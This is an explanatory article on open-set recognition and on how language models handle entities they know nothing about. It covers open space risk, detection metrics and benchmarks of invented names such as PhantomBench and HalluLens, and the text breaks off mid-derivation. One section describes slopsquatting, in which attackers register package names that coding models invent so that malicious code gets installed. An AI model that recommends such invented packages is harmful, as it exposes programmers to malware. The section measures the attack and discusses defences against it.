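# Teaching language models to recognize entities they have never learned about

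## Known and unknown classes, and what an unknown entity is for a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict how a text continues, and in doing so they pick up facts about many people, places and works. They learn nothing about many others, because the training text never mentioned them or because they do not exist, but users ask about those too. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, about an invented athlete: "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" A model can reply with a date, and a whole biography if the user asks for more, or it can say that it has no information about the player. Gemma 2 said it had no information, but it made up an answer when the researchers artificially strengthened an internal signal that normally accompanies names the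 model recognizes.

An *entity* is a particular named thing, such as a person, place, work, event or product. It is a *known entity* for a model that can recall correct facts about it and an *unknown entity* for a model that can recall none, whether the thing is real or invented. *Abstention* means declining to give the requested fact. A model that always abstained would never invent facts, but it would be useless, so the aim is to abstain on unknown entities and still answer questions about known ones. People who build image classifiers met a similar problem years earlier and call it open-set recognition.

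### Closed sets, open sets and open space

A classifier assigns each input to one of a list of classes. In the closed-set setting, every input belongs to a class from the training data. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, illustrate this with handwritten digits. A closed-set model trains on images of 0 and 1, and afterwards its inputs are only 0s and 1s. In the open-set setting, the inputs also include 2s and 3s, which a closed-set model can only label as 0 or 1. An open-set classifier must both distinguish 0 from 1 and reject inputs from any other class.

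*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper to state the problem formally. It focused on the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Suppose the class of interest is "dog" and the training data also contain frogs and birds. The classifier labels everything on the dogs' side of the boundary a dog, even a raccoon that lies far from every dog in the training data. Maximizing the distance to the nearest examples, called the margin, determines where the boundary falls between the known classes, but it doesn't limit how far the region labeled "dog" extends beyond them.

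Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known data *open space*, and their remedy is to charge the classifier for claiming it. Let $f(x)=1$ where the classifier recognizes the class of interest and $f(x)=0$ elsewhere. Let $O$ be the open space and $S_O$ a large ball that contains both $O$ and the positive training examples. Open space risk is then

$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}.$$

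In words: of all the space that the classifier labels "dog", what fraction lies far from any known example?

As a one-dimensional example of this ratio, suppose each photograph is reduced to a number between 0 and 10, the training dogs lie between 2 and 3, and anything within half a unit of them counts as near. A classifier with one boundary, at 1.5, labels everything from 1.5 to 10 as dog. Of those 8.5 units, 2 are near the training dogs and 6.5 are open space, so the risk is 6.5/8.5, or about 0.76. Adding a second boundary at 4 shrinks the dog region to 2.5 units, of which only 0.5 are open, and the risk falls to 0.2. If the scale ran to 100 instead of 10, the risk would rise to 0.98 with one boundary but stay at 0.2 with two. The 1-vs-set machine, the solution Scheirer and colleagues proposed, also adds a second boundary, a plane parallel to the first.

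Keeping open space risk low is easy if one does not mind rejecting nearly every dog. The full definition therefore balances it against the empirical risk $R_\varepsilon$, the error on the training data, and open-set recognition becomes the search for the function that minimizes the sum

$$R_O(f)+\lambda_r R_\varepsilon(f),$$

where the constant $\lambda_r$ sets how much training errors weigh. The definition is less exact than it looks. Someone has to decide where "near" ends, and volume is a poor stand-in for how often unknown inputs really fall in a region. Scheirer and colleagues chose volume because nobody knows the distribution of the unknown classes, and they present the ratio as only one theoretical possibility.

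They also proposed a number for how open a problem is, computed from counts of the classes in training, in testing and among the targets to identify. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, noticed that the formula can go negative: with 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 test classes it gives about −0.05. Their corrected version drops the targets,

$$O^{*}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\,|C_{\text{train}}|}{|C_{\text{train}}|+|C_{\text{test}}|}},$$

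and yields 0.11 for the same counts. A common benchmark, which trains on six of the ten digits and tests on all ten, scores 0.13. A closed problem scores 0.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Rejecting unseen classes has two close neighbours. One is detecting any change in the data. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish two sorts of change with a classifier of cats and dogs. If the training dogs sat on grass and a test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, the inputs have changed but the right label has not; this is covariate shift. If a fox appears, no label in the list is right, and this is semantic shift. The other neighbouring task is predicting the classifier's own errors, including errors on perfectly ordinary inputs. A detector for each task would treat the same four photographs differently:

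| Photograph, and the label the classifier gave | Rejecting unseen classes | Detecting any change | Predicting own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass, "dog" | accept | accept | accept |
| Dog on grass, "cat" | accept | accept | flag |
| Dog in raincoat, "dog" | accept | flag | accept |
| Fox, "dog" | flag | flag | flag |

Taken literally, *out-of-distribution detection* covers any input from a different source than the training data. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), most work published under that name looks only for new classes, which makes it the same problem as open-set recognition. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, and avoid extra training data. Researchers on out-of-distribution detection treat one dataset as known and others as unknown, and they often train on additional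 outliers.

Confusion over the tasks has affected how methods are evaluated. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, observed that papers on out-of-distribution detection commonly state the goal of catching a classifier's mistakes but test whether a score separates outliers from ordinary inputs. Such a test rewards a method for accepting an ordinary input even when the classifier gets it wrong. The group compared methods from all these research traditions on catching the classifier's mistakes, across many kinds of shift, and found that the simplest method, which uses the classifier's own highest probability as the score, performed best overall.

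That result does not make the highest probability a good detector of unseen classes. Classifiers that can reject an input are an old idea, and C. K. Chow worked out optimal thresholds for them. But Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, explain that these classifiers reject inputs that are ambiguous between known classes, and an input from an unknown class need not be ambiguous. Boult et al., in *Learning and the Unknown*, summarize this as "uncertain is not unknown". For example, a support vector machine's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so the inputs least like the training data can get the most confident labels.

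### Scores, and how to grade them

To reject anything, a system needs a score that is high for known inputs and low for unknown ones, and a threshold below which it rejects. A neural network offers two natural places to look for such a score. It passes an input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list at a given layer is a *hidden state*; papers on vision usually say "features". From the last hidden state the network computes one raw number per class, the *logit*. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

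$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so "cat" gets 0.95 and "dog" 0.05. The larger probability is the *softmax confidence*. The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so softmax divides the whole space of possible inputs among a fixed set of classes, as *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) points out. No probability is left for "none of these", which is one reason confidence can be high even when the input is an airplane.

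Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither the logits nor the hidden state directly shows whether an input belongs to a new class. A score from the logits measures whether the network is uncertain between its labels, while a score from the hidden state measures whether the input's representation is far from those of the training data. Either score can miss a new class. For example, a network trained only to separate cats from dogs has not needed to represent what makes an airplane different from both.

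Two measures are standard for testing how well a score separates known items from unknown ones. One is *AUROC*, the chance that the score ranks a random known item above a random unknown one. For example, three known items might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three unknown items 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The known item scores higher in eight of the nine possible known-unknown pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.7, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

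The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and this area gives the same number. The curve plots the share of known items accepted against the share of unknown items accepted as the threshold falls. In the example, two thirds of the known items are accepted before any unknown item, and the rest are accepted after one of the three unknown items but before the other two. The area is therefore ⅓ × ⅔ + ⅔ × 1 = 8/9.

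AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a deployed system uses one. *FPR@95* is the share of unknown items the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known items. With only three known items, reaching 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold must drop to 0.4. The system then also accepts the unknown item at 0.7, and FPR@95 is one in three. A single item can affect the two measures very differently. If the known item at 0.4 had scored 0.1 instead, AUROC would fall to 0.67, while FPR@95 would jump to 100%, because a threshold low enough to accept that item would also accept every unknown item.

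### From classes to entities

A language model is also literally a classifier, whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes text one token at a time. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network produces a hidden state $z$, and a final layer gives each token $v$ in the vocabulary a logit $w_v^\top z+b_v$. The model then takes the token with the highest logit or draws one at random according to the probabilities. But treating tokens as the classes does not help identify Wilson Brown as unknown. The question contains no unseen tokens, and the model has processed the words "Wilson" and "Brown" many times, but it has no knowledge of the player they name together.

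It is more useful to treat an entity as roughly the counterpart of a class. Passages that mention the entity then correspond to training images, a correct answer about a known entity to a correct label, and abstention to rejection. Text classification already includes open-set problems. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) lists several, including matching a chatbot user's request to a known intent or to none, and attributing a text to a known author or to an impostor. These tasks still have a fixed list of labels, whereas questions to a language model do not.

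Without a list of the entities in a model's training data, openness and open space are hard to measure. Openness, as defined by Scheirer and colleagues or by Geng and colleagues, requires a count of training classes, and nobody has a count of the entities in a training corpus. Open space is the region far from known data, but the training data of many models are proprietary. Liu and colleagues add that even with access, the data are so large that the usual statistics are impractical to compute, and that a small sample could bias them. If the corpus is open, searching it directly can help. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) describes using Infini-gram, a search tool for very large text collections, to find entities that a model never came across in training. If the corpus is closed, researchers have to question the model and check its answers. With either method, an entity is known or unknown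 only to a particular model. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) makes this explicit for concepts in models that match images to text. It counts a concept as recognized when the similarity between the image and the concept's text exceeds a threshold set for each model, so the same picture can be known to one model and unknown to another.

Knowledge of an entity also comes in degrees, whereas a class in a standard open-set benchmark is either in the training set or not. An entity may appear in a million documents or in two, and a model may recall a footballer's club but get the birthplace wrong. Ferrando and colleagues label an entity known if the model gets at least two attributes right and unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the rest. This separates the two groups clearly but excludes the entities on which the decision to abstain is hardest.

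Names are also made of familiar parts. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) invents entities by cutting up the names of real events and works and recombining the pieces, which yields names such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". An invented festival's name looks just like a real one's, whereas an image of a house number looks nothing like an ape or a bear. The parts also carry information, so anyone can guess that the Melbourne festival takes place in Melbourne and shows short films. Geng and colleagues use the term "unknown known" for classes with no training examples but some description, and separate them from classes about which training offered nothing. An unfamiliar name is often closer to an unknown known than to a wholly unknown class, and a model that guesses correctly from the name's parts can appear to know the entity.

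Finally, a program can count a classifier's rejections directly, but a language model's refusals are harder to count because they are free text. The model may decline in many different ways, or express doubt and then supply a date anyway. With random sampling, it may decline on one run and invent an answer on the next. Whether it abstains also depends on how the question is phrased. When Jung and Gonen asked six models outright whether a non-existent thing existed, the models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time. They failed 33.4% of the time when asked what the thing meant, which assumes that it exists. Open-set recognition has no counterpart to this effect because an image classifier always faces the same question.

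### Four ways of not knowing

"The model does not know" can describe four situations, and open-set recognition fits them unequally.

An invented name, such as Wilson Brown, is the simplest example of an unknown entity. There are no facts to recall, so any detail in the reply is a fabrication. A real entity that never appeared in training puts the model in the same position. Ferrando and colleagues tested the titles of 283 songs released after their models' training data ended. The internal signal for unknown entities was active more often and the signal for known entities less often, although some titles may have overlapped with earlier text. Nothing the model learned distinguishes a new song from an invented one. The reply "that song does not exist" would be false for a real song, but "I don't know that song" is correct in both cases and corresponds to rejecting an unseen class. Open-set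 recognition addresses these two situations.

Rarely seen entities fit the division between known and unknown classes less well. Under a benchmark's rules, a class with three training images is known, and the system should accept it. But a language model that saw a name in three training documents may recall one fact about it and invent the rest. Jung and Gonen found that models behave similarly enough on invented concepts and rare real ones for the invented concepts to serve as a proxy, which suggests that methods for unseen entities will have some effect on rare ones too. The theory of open-set recognition does not specify how much a model must know about a rare entity before it should answer, so that threshold has to be chosen.

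The remaining case is a well-known entity about which the model lacks one fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. A blog review of the paper describes a circuit that makes the model refuse by default unless signals for known entities switch it off. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact in question, so the model invents an answer. *Familiarity*, whether the model recognizes the entity, therefore does not guarantee *reliability*, how often its answers about the entity are correct. Even a perfect open-set detector would correctly accept Karpathy's name, so it would not prevent the invented answer. Catching that answer is part of the task of predicting one's own errors.

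## Building a set of unknown entities and measuring what models say about them

Testing whether a model abstains on unknown entities requires names the model can recall nothing about. No list of such names exists, so researchers rely on one of four signs: the name is rare in a training corpus, the model gets questions about it wrong, the entity appeared after the training data ended, or somebody invented the name. Each sign is wrong for some entities, and a test with wrong labels can penalize a model for answering correctly or reward it for declining to answer questions about entities it knows.

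### Four ways to label an entity unknown

If the training text is public, a program can count how often it mentions an entity. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Finding the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both entities and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

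People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, which the model mostly got wrong both times. So having more relevant documents in the training data very likely causes better recall.

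When a model's training corpus is not public, an entity's popularity can stand in for how often it appears there. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, 14,000 questions generated from the public database Wikidata, and measured each entity's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular entities. A model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so greater size helped mostly with popular entities. The link between popularity and recall is weaker in some recent models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three popularity groups and found that GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the facts in the two less popular groups and 47% in the most popular one, while Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% in all three.

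Counting only the documents that name an entity can mislead, because the name may be common while the fact in question is rare. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents naming the question's entity no longer predicted accuracy among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. The counts are also noisy. They read 300 documents that had been counted as relevant and found the answer in 33% and something useful in another 27%. They discarded questions with a count of zero as probable program errors, but a study of unknown entities would need the genuine zeros.

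Checking the model's own answers shows what it knows without guessing what was in its training data. Ferrando and colleagues labeled their entities this way. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) did the same with PopQA, counting a question as known if the model answered it correctly when always picking the most probable next token. The share of known questions ranged from about 11% to 27% across models, so each model needs its own labels. A different way of picking tokens could also change the labels.

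A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Mallen and colleagues found that models often name the right country for obscure entities, probably by inferring it from the entity's name. Conversely, a model may decline to state a fact it could recall. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, declined to answer 83% of questions based on Wikipedia articles. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which people models recognize, found that some models always produced a confident biography. The study therefore counts a person as recognized only if the reply states something true of that person, whether or not the model sounds sure.

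A model cannot have learned about an entity that did not exist when its training data ended. In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) indexed entities by their date of origin, so that researchers can select those newer than a given model. They hid parts of sentences from the entities' Wikipedia articles and measured how well models predicted the missing text. Models predicted it better when they were also given a definition of the entity, but they still had difficulty making inferences about new entities. This method is useful because the names are real and users will ask about these entities. But a model may have seen a newer entity's name in training, because studios announce films years ahead and a new company may take an old name. The entities also stop being unknown once developers train models on newer text.

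Inventing an entity gives the clearest label, because there are no facts about it to recall. This can fail if the name happens to belong to something real. Researchers also have to separate invented entities from famous fictional ones, because a model can recall a great deal about Sherlock Holmes even though he never lived. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats fictional and newly invented entities as separate groups. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which measures whether models believe an entity is real, uses about fifty names each of real entities, fictional entities, and invented entities such as "Dornwick Plateau". The researchers searched the web for every invented name. They also removed five entities that the model misjudged, four of them invented, which makes the remaining set easier.

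### How PhantomBench works

Jung and Gonen released PhantomBench in June 2026. It contains 36,901 invented technical terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 invented entities, including festivals, elections, accidents and creative works.

To recombine parts of real names, a program counts the two- and three-word sequences within each category of entity. It treats frequent sequences, such as "Methods in", as reusable patterns and less frequent ones, such as "Intelligent Human", as specific content. It then joins the two to name a conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". For technical terms, the program replaces half the words of a real term, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, it blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changes "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry".

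The program then searches for each candidate in Dolma, a public corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. It tries four capitalizations of the name and discards the candidate if it finds any match.

The surviving names go into four types of prompt. One type asks whether the thing exists, for example "Is there anything called 'X'?" The other three ask what it means, when it happened, or where it took place, which all presuppose that it exists.

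A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judges whether each reply abstains. Its instructions state that the thing does not exist, so it only has to decide whether the reply treats the thing as real. A reply counts as abstention if it expresses doubt, asks for context or suggests that the user meant something else. The fabrication rate is the share of replies that do not abstain. To check the judge, four people classified 120 replies, and the judge agreed with the group at least as well as any one person did.

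Two people also rated a sample of the names on a five-point scale for plausibility and for specificity, meaning how much a name seems to refer to one particular thing. Invented entities averaged 3.7 for plausibility and 2.6 for specificity, while rare real ones averaged 4.3 and 3.6. Only the difference in specificity was statistically significant, but with just 12 rare real entities, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in plausibility.

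### What PhantomBench found

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were tested on the full set. Their average fabrication rates for dates (22%) and places (29%) fell between the 16% for existence and the 33% for meanings mentioned earlier. Gemma 3 12B raises all four averages because it fabricated 73% of the time overall, compared with 34% for Mistral 7B and 7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without Gemma 3, the average falls to about 10% for existence and 23% for meanings, so the typical rate is much lower, but questions that presuppose existence still lead to more fabrication.

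Jung and Gonen tested larger models, reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering), and commercial models on a subset of 1,200 entities. The table gives some of the fabrication rates, in percent.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 13.6 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
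| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion to about the same level as in the smallest model. The larger Llama model fabricated more than the smaller one on every type of prompt.

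The two reasoning models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, did much better when asked whether something existed than when asked for details about it. GPT-OSS said that fewer than 5% of the invented entities existed, yet gave a location for 80% of them when asked where they were. The study includes no version of either model without reasoning training, so some other part of their training may be responsible. More reasoning seemed to help, as GPT-OSS gave a location only 68% of the time at the medium setting. But at that setting it finished only about half of its answers to questions about place before hitting the length limit, and the rates leave out the unfinished ones.

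Specialized training had mixed effects on how often models fabricated answers about invented terms from their specialty. A medical version of Gemma fabricated answers 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model. A medical version of Mistral fabricated more often than the general model, 76% compared with 67%.

A low fabrication rate may also reflect a general reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen therefore gave models the same prompts about common concepts, which appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained far more on invented concepts than on common ones. However, the three that abstained most on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more than the others on common ones. When models abstained on common concepts, they more often treated the concept as real and declined only to give the detail, for example because the concept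 has no date.

A reply that abstains can still contain false information. Of 64 abstentions that the researchers read, 23 also made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 included some false information. Scoring only whether the model abstained misses these errors.

The set would be more useful if it also predicted behavior on rare real concepts, defined here as those with at most 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare concepts and 0.322 with those on common ones. A linear relationship therefore accounts for about 57% of the variation for rare concepts and 10% for common ones. Models and prompts that produce many fabrications about invented concepts tend to produce many about rare ones too. But the study did not establish which rare concepts each model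 knew, so the correlation cannot show whether models abstained on the ones they didn't know. The 64 combinations also reuse the same eight models, which makes them weaker evidence than 64 independent measurements.

The main weakness of PhantomBench is its names. Some, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" and "Hama Battle of Fort", read like scrambled text, and a model might decline because of the odd word order. Others, such as "Delta Air train crash", are closer to descriptions than names. A search for the exact words cannot rule out a real event that people describe differently, or one that got its name after 2023, when Dolma's text ends. The set also leaves out people, so it cannot test cases like Wilson Brown.

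Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain correctly on the invented names. They expect search to help less with rare things for which it returns a few matches. Some users also cannot allow search for privacy or security reasons.

### Earlier sets and models released in 2026

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already built a set called UnknownBench in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*. One part uses a fantasy name generator to make up animals, foods, countries, medicines and sports, and puts them into the same question templates as real ones, so "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" is paired with "What is the capital city of France?" Another part replaces a noun in a real question with an invented one, as in "What is the orange stuff on my Wazzasoft?" A third part asks questions with false premises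 about familiar things, such as why human blood is colorless.

Over all three parts, GPT-4 declined 65% of the unanswerable questions and 12% of the answerable ones. Before chat training, Llama 2 7B declined about 7% of both groups. After chat training, it declined 26% of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones. The researchers identified these replies by searching for words of apology, denial or abstention, a method that closely matched human judgment when they checked it.

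HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, contains two sorts of invented names. A program makes the first sort by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checks the results against databases of species and drugs. Language models generate the second sort, which are names for made-up businesses, events and products, and a web search confirms that nothing by that name exists. Models often recognize names they generated themselves, so two models propose names and a third combines them.

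All 13 models in the study accepted recombined names as real more often than brainstormed ones. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the brainstormed ones, Llama 3.1 405B accepted 11% and 2%, and Mistral 7B accepted 95% and 78%. Familiar parts may make a false name more convincing, but the subjects also differ, because all the recombined names are species or medicines and none of the brainstormed ones are. The models' ranking also depends on how cautious they are. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 20% of recombined names, but it also declined 83% of questions based on Wikipedia, whereas GPT-4o declined 4%.

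At least one family of models released in October 2026 still abstains far more often on brainstormed names than on recombined ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares new versions of the open Apertus models with their predecessors on HalluLens. In the model with 8 billion parameters, abstention rose from 27% to 87% on brainstormed names but only from 19% to 38% on recombined names. In the model with 70 billion parameters, it rose from 62% to 88% on brainstormed names and from 16% to 29% on recombined names. Fabrication in short answers about real entities did not improve. Progress on obviously new names is therefore weak evidence of progress on names assembled from real parts, or on real entities that a model knows poorly.

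The newest commercial models can also be misled by invented entities when they read false claims about them. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), AI agents posted false claims about non-existent entities on a simulated social network, and models then made recommendations. Claude Opus 5 recommended the non-existent entity 15% of the time, GPT-5.5 about 36% and the open model Qwen3-32B 76%. These rates are not comparable with those from questions asked without such posts, because the posts gave the models evidence that the entity existed.

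### Controls for a fair test

A model that answers the question about France and declines the one about Eprurg may have recognized that it knows nothing about Eprurg. But it may instead be answering only about famous places, or declining any name whose spelling looks odd. A test needs more names to distinguish these explanations.

Obscure real names are the most important addition to a set of famous and invented names. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish models, uses 42 famous, 42 obscure real and 42 invented names for each of four groups: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. If a model treats the obscure real names like the invented ones, its behavior probably depends on familiarity. If it treats them differently, either it has learned something about the obscure entities or the invented names have some feature that marks them as invented.

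Length can be such a feature, because an unusual name often takes more tokens. In two of the Polish models, the names of famous athletes averaged 3.2 tokens, obscure ones 4.0 and invented ones 3.9, so a score that only counted tokens would tend to separate famous athletes from both other groups. The other two models divide text differently. Their averages were 6.2, 6.0 and 6.8, so the same score would tend to separate invented athletes from real ones. Name lengths therefore have to match under the tokenizer of every model in the test.

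Even names of equal length differ in spelling. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), another study of Polish models, trained a simple classifier on letter sequences alone, and it separated the classes of names with an AUROC of 0.786. The familiarity measure being tested, which was read from the models' hidden states, reached 0.859 to 0.934. Spelling could explain much, but not all, of that result. The study recommends testing only with real entities, such as ones from after the training cutoff, so that a detector cannot succeed by spotting made-up words.

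The question and the answer format must also be the same for known and unknown names. UnknownBench uses the same question templates for both groups for this reason. The answer format can matter even more than the question. *PhantomFill* (2026) found that the rate at which models made up information rose from 2% to 100% when the output format required a value. Testing known names in free text and unknown names in a form with required fields would therefore mostly measure the effect of the format.

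Near-miss names differ slightly from real ones, by a letter or a swapped word. They are useful for testing whether a model can detect that a whole name is wrong when its parts are familiar, as with the recombined species in HalluLens. Evaluators also have to decide how to score replies that refer to the real entity. If a user misspells a name, asking whether they meant the real one may be the most helpful reply, and PhantomBench counts this as abstention. A model that answers about the real entity without pointing out the different name has not invented any facts, but it has attributed them to the wrong name.

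Finally, the judge needs to be given information about which names are real. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) had three language models look for planted errors in computer code. When the error was an invented package name, all three missed it 83.5% of the time, compared with about half the time for other errors. A judge without outside information has the same difficulty as the model it is grading. PhantomBench avoids this problem by stating in the judge's instructions that the name does not exist.

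### Invented software packages

Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes name packages that do not exist. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name, so an attacker can query a model, collect the names it invents and upload malicious code under one of them. If the model later suggests that name to a programmer who installs the package, the attacker's code runs. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

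In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models from 2023 and 2024 mention packages that do not exist when writing code. Across 576,000 pieces of code, an average of 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov repeated the measurement with nearly 200,000 pieces of code from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so it no longer lagged behind the commercial models. However, the best new model was no better than the best one in the earlier study.

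The models rank differently depending on whether invented names are counted as a share of packages mentioned or of replies. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned, but only 2.2% of its replies contained one, the lowest share of any model. It returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and a reply without code cannot contain an invented package. As in the tests with invented entities, abstention lowers the fabrication rate whether or not the model declines the right questions.

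Package names can be mislabeled even though a registry lists every name in use. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many real packages as invented because their lists were out of date and because a package can have one name for installation and another inside a program. For example, a programmer installs "opencv-python" but writes "import cv2". Checking every name against the live registries and correcting these errors lowered each model's measured rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

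After the corrections, the five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once, although registry rules block some of the names. Of these 104 names, 54 are one character away from the name of a real package. By November 2026, about six months after the models produced the study's 2,282 invented names, people had registered 25 of them. At least one of the new packages carried malware, while others may be harmless reservations by researchers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

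How often models invent package names also depends on the prompt. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a programmer's own computer. The models invented packages in 0% to 10% of cases on routine tasks, and in 40% to 73% on prompts designed to bait them into it. Looking up each name on PyPI catches those that nobody has registered, but once an attacker registers a name, the lookup no longer catches it. Raj and Sahu therefore add a classifier that flags existing packages that look suspicious from their name and registry information. Even after the name is registered, it remains an unknown entity for the model that invented it.

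## Why a classifier is confident about classes it has never seen

The simplest score for separating known items from unknown ones is the classifier's confidence, since every classifier already computes it. Image classifiers are often very confident about objects from classes they never trained on, but they tend to be even more confident about objects from classes they know. Confidence is therefore still useful for separating the two, even though it is misleading as a probability.

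### What softmax leaves out

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and frogs produces logits of 5, 1 and 0 for one photograph and 1, −3 and −4 for another. The first photograph matches "cat" much more strongly, but softmax gives "cat" a probability of 97.6% both times. The second set of logits is the first with 4 subtracted from each, and adding the same constant $c$ to every logit never changes the probabilities, because the factor $e^c$ cancels:

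$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^c\,e^{z_k}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. An input that matches no class well still gets a confident label if it matches one class less badly than the others.

The gaps do not have to be large. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses this sensitivity to explain why networks seldom spread probability evenly over the classes, even for inputs that belong to none of them.

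### Confidence far from the training data

The gaps can also grow because an input lies far from all the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The units in these networks pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

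For any given input, each unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on-off patterns therefore divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Now multiply an image by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one forever. There the logit of class $k$ is

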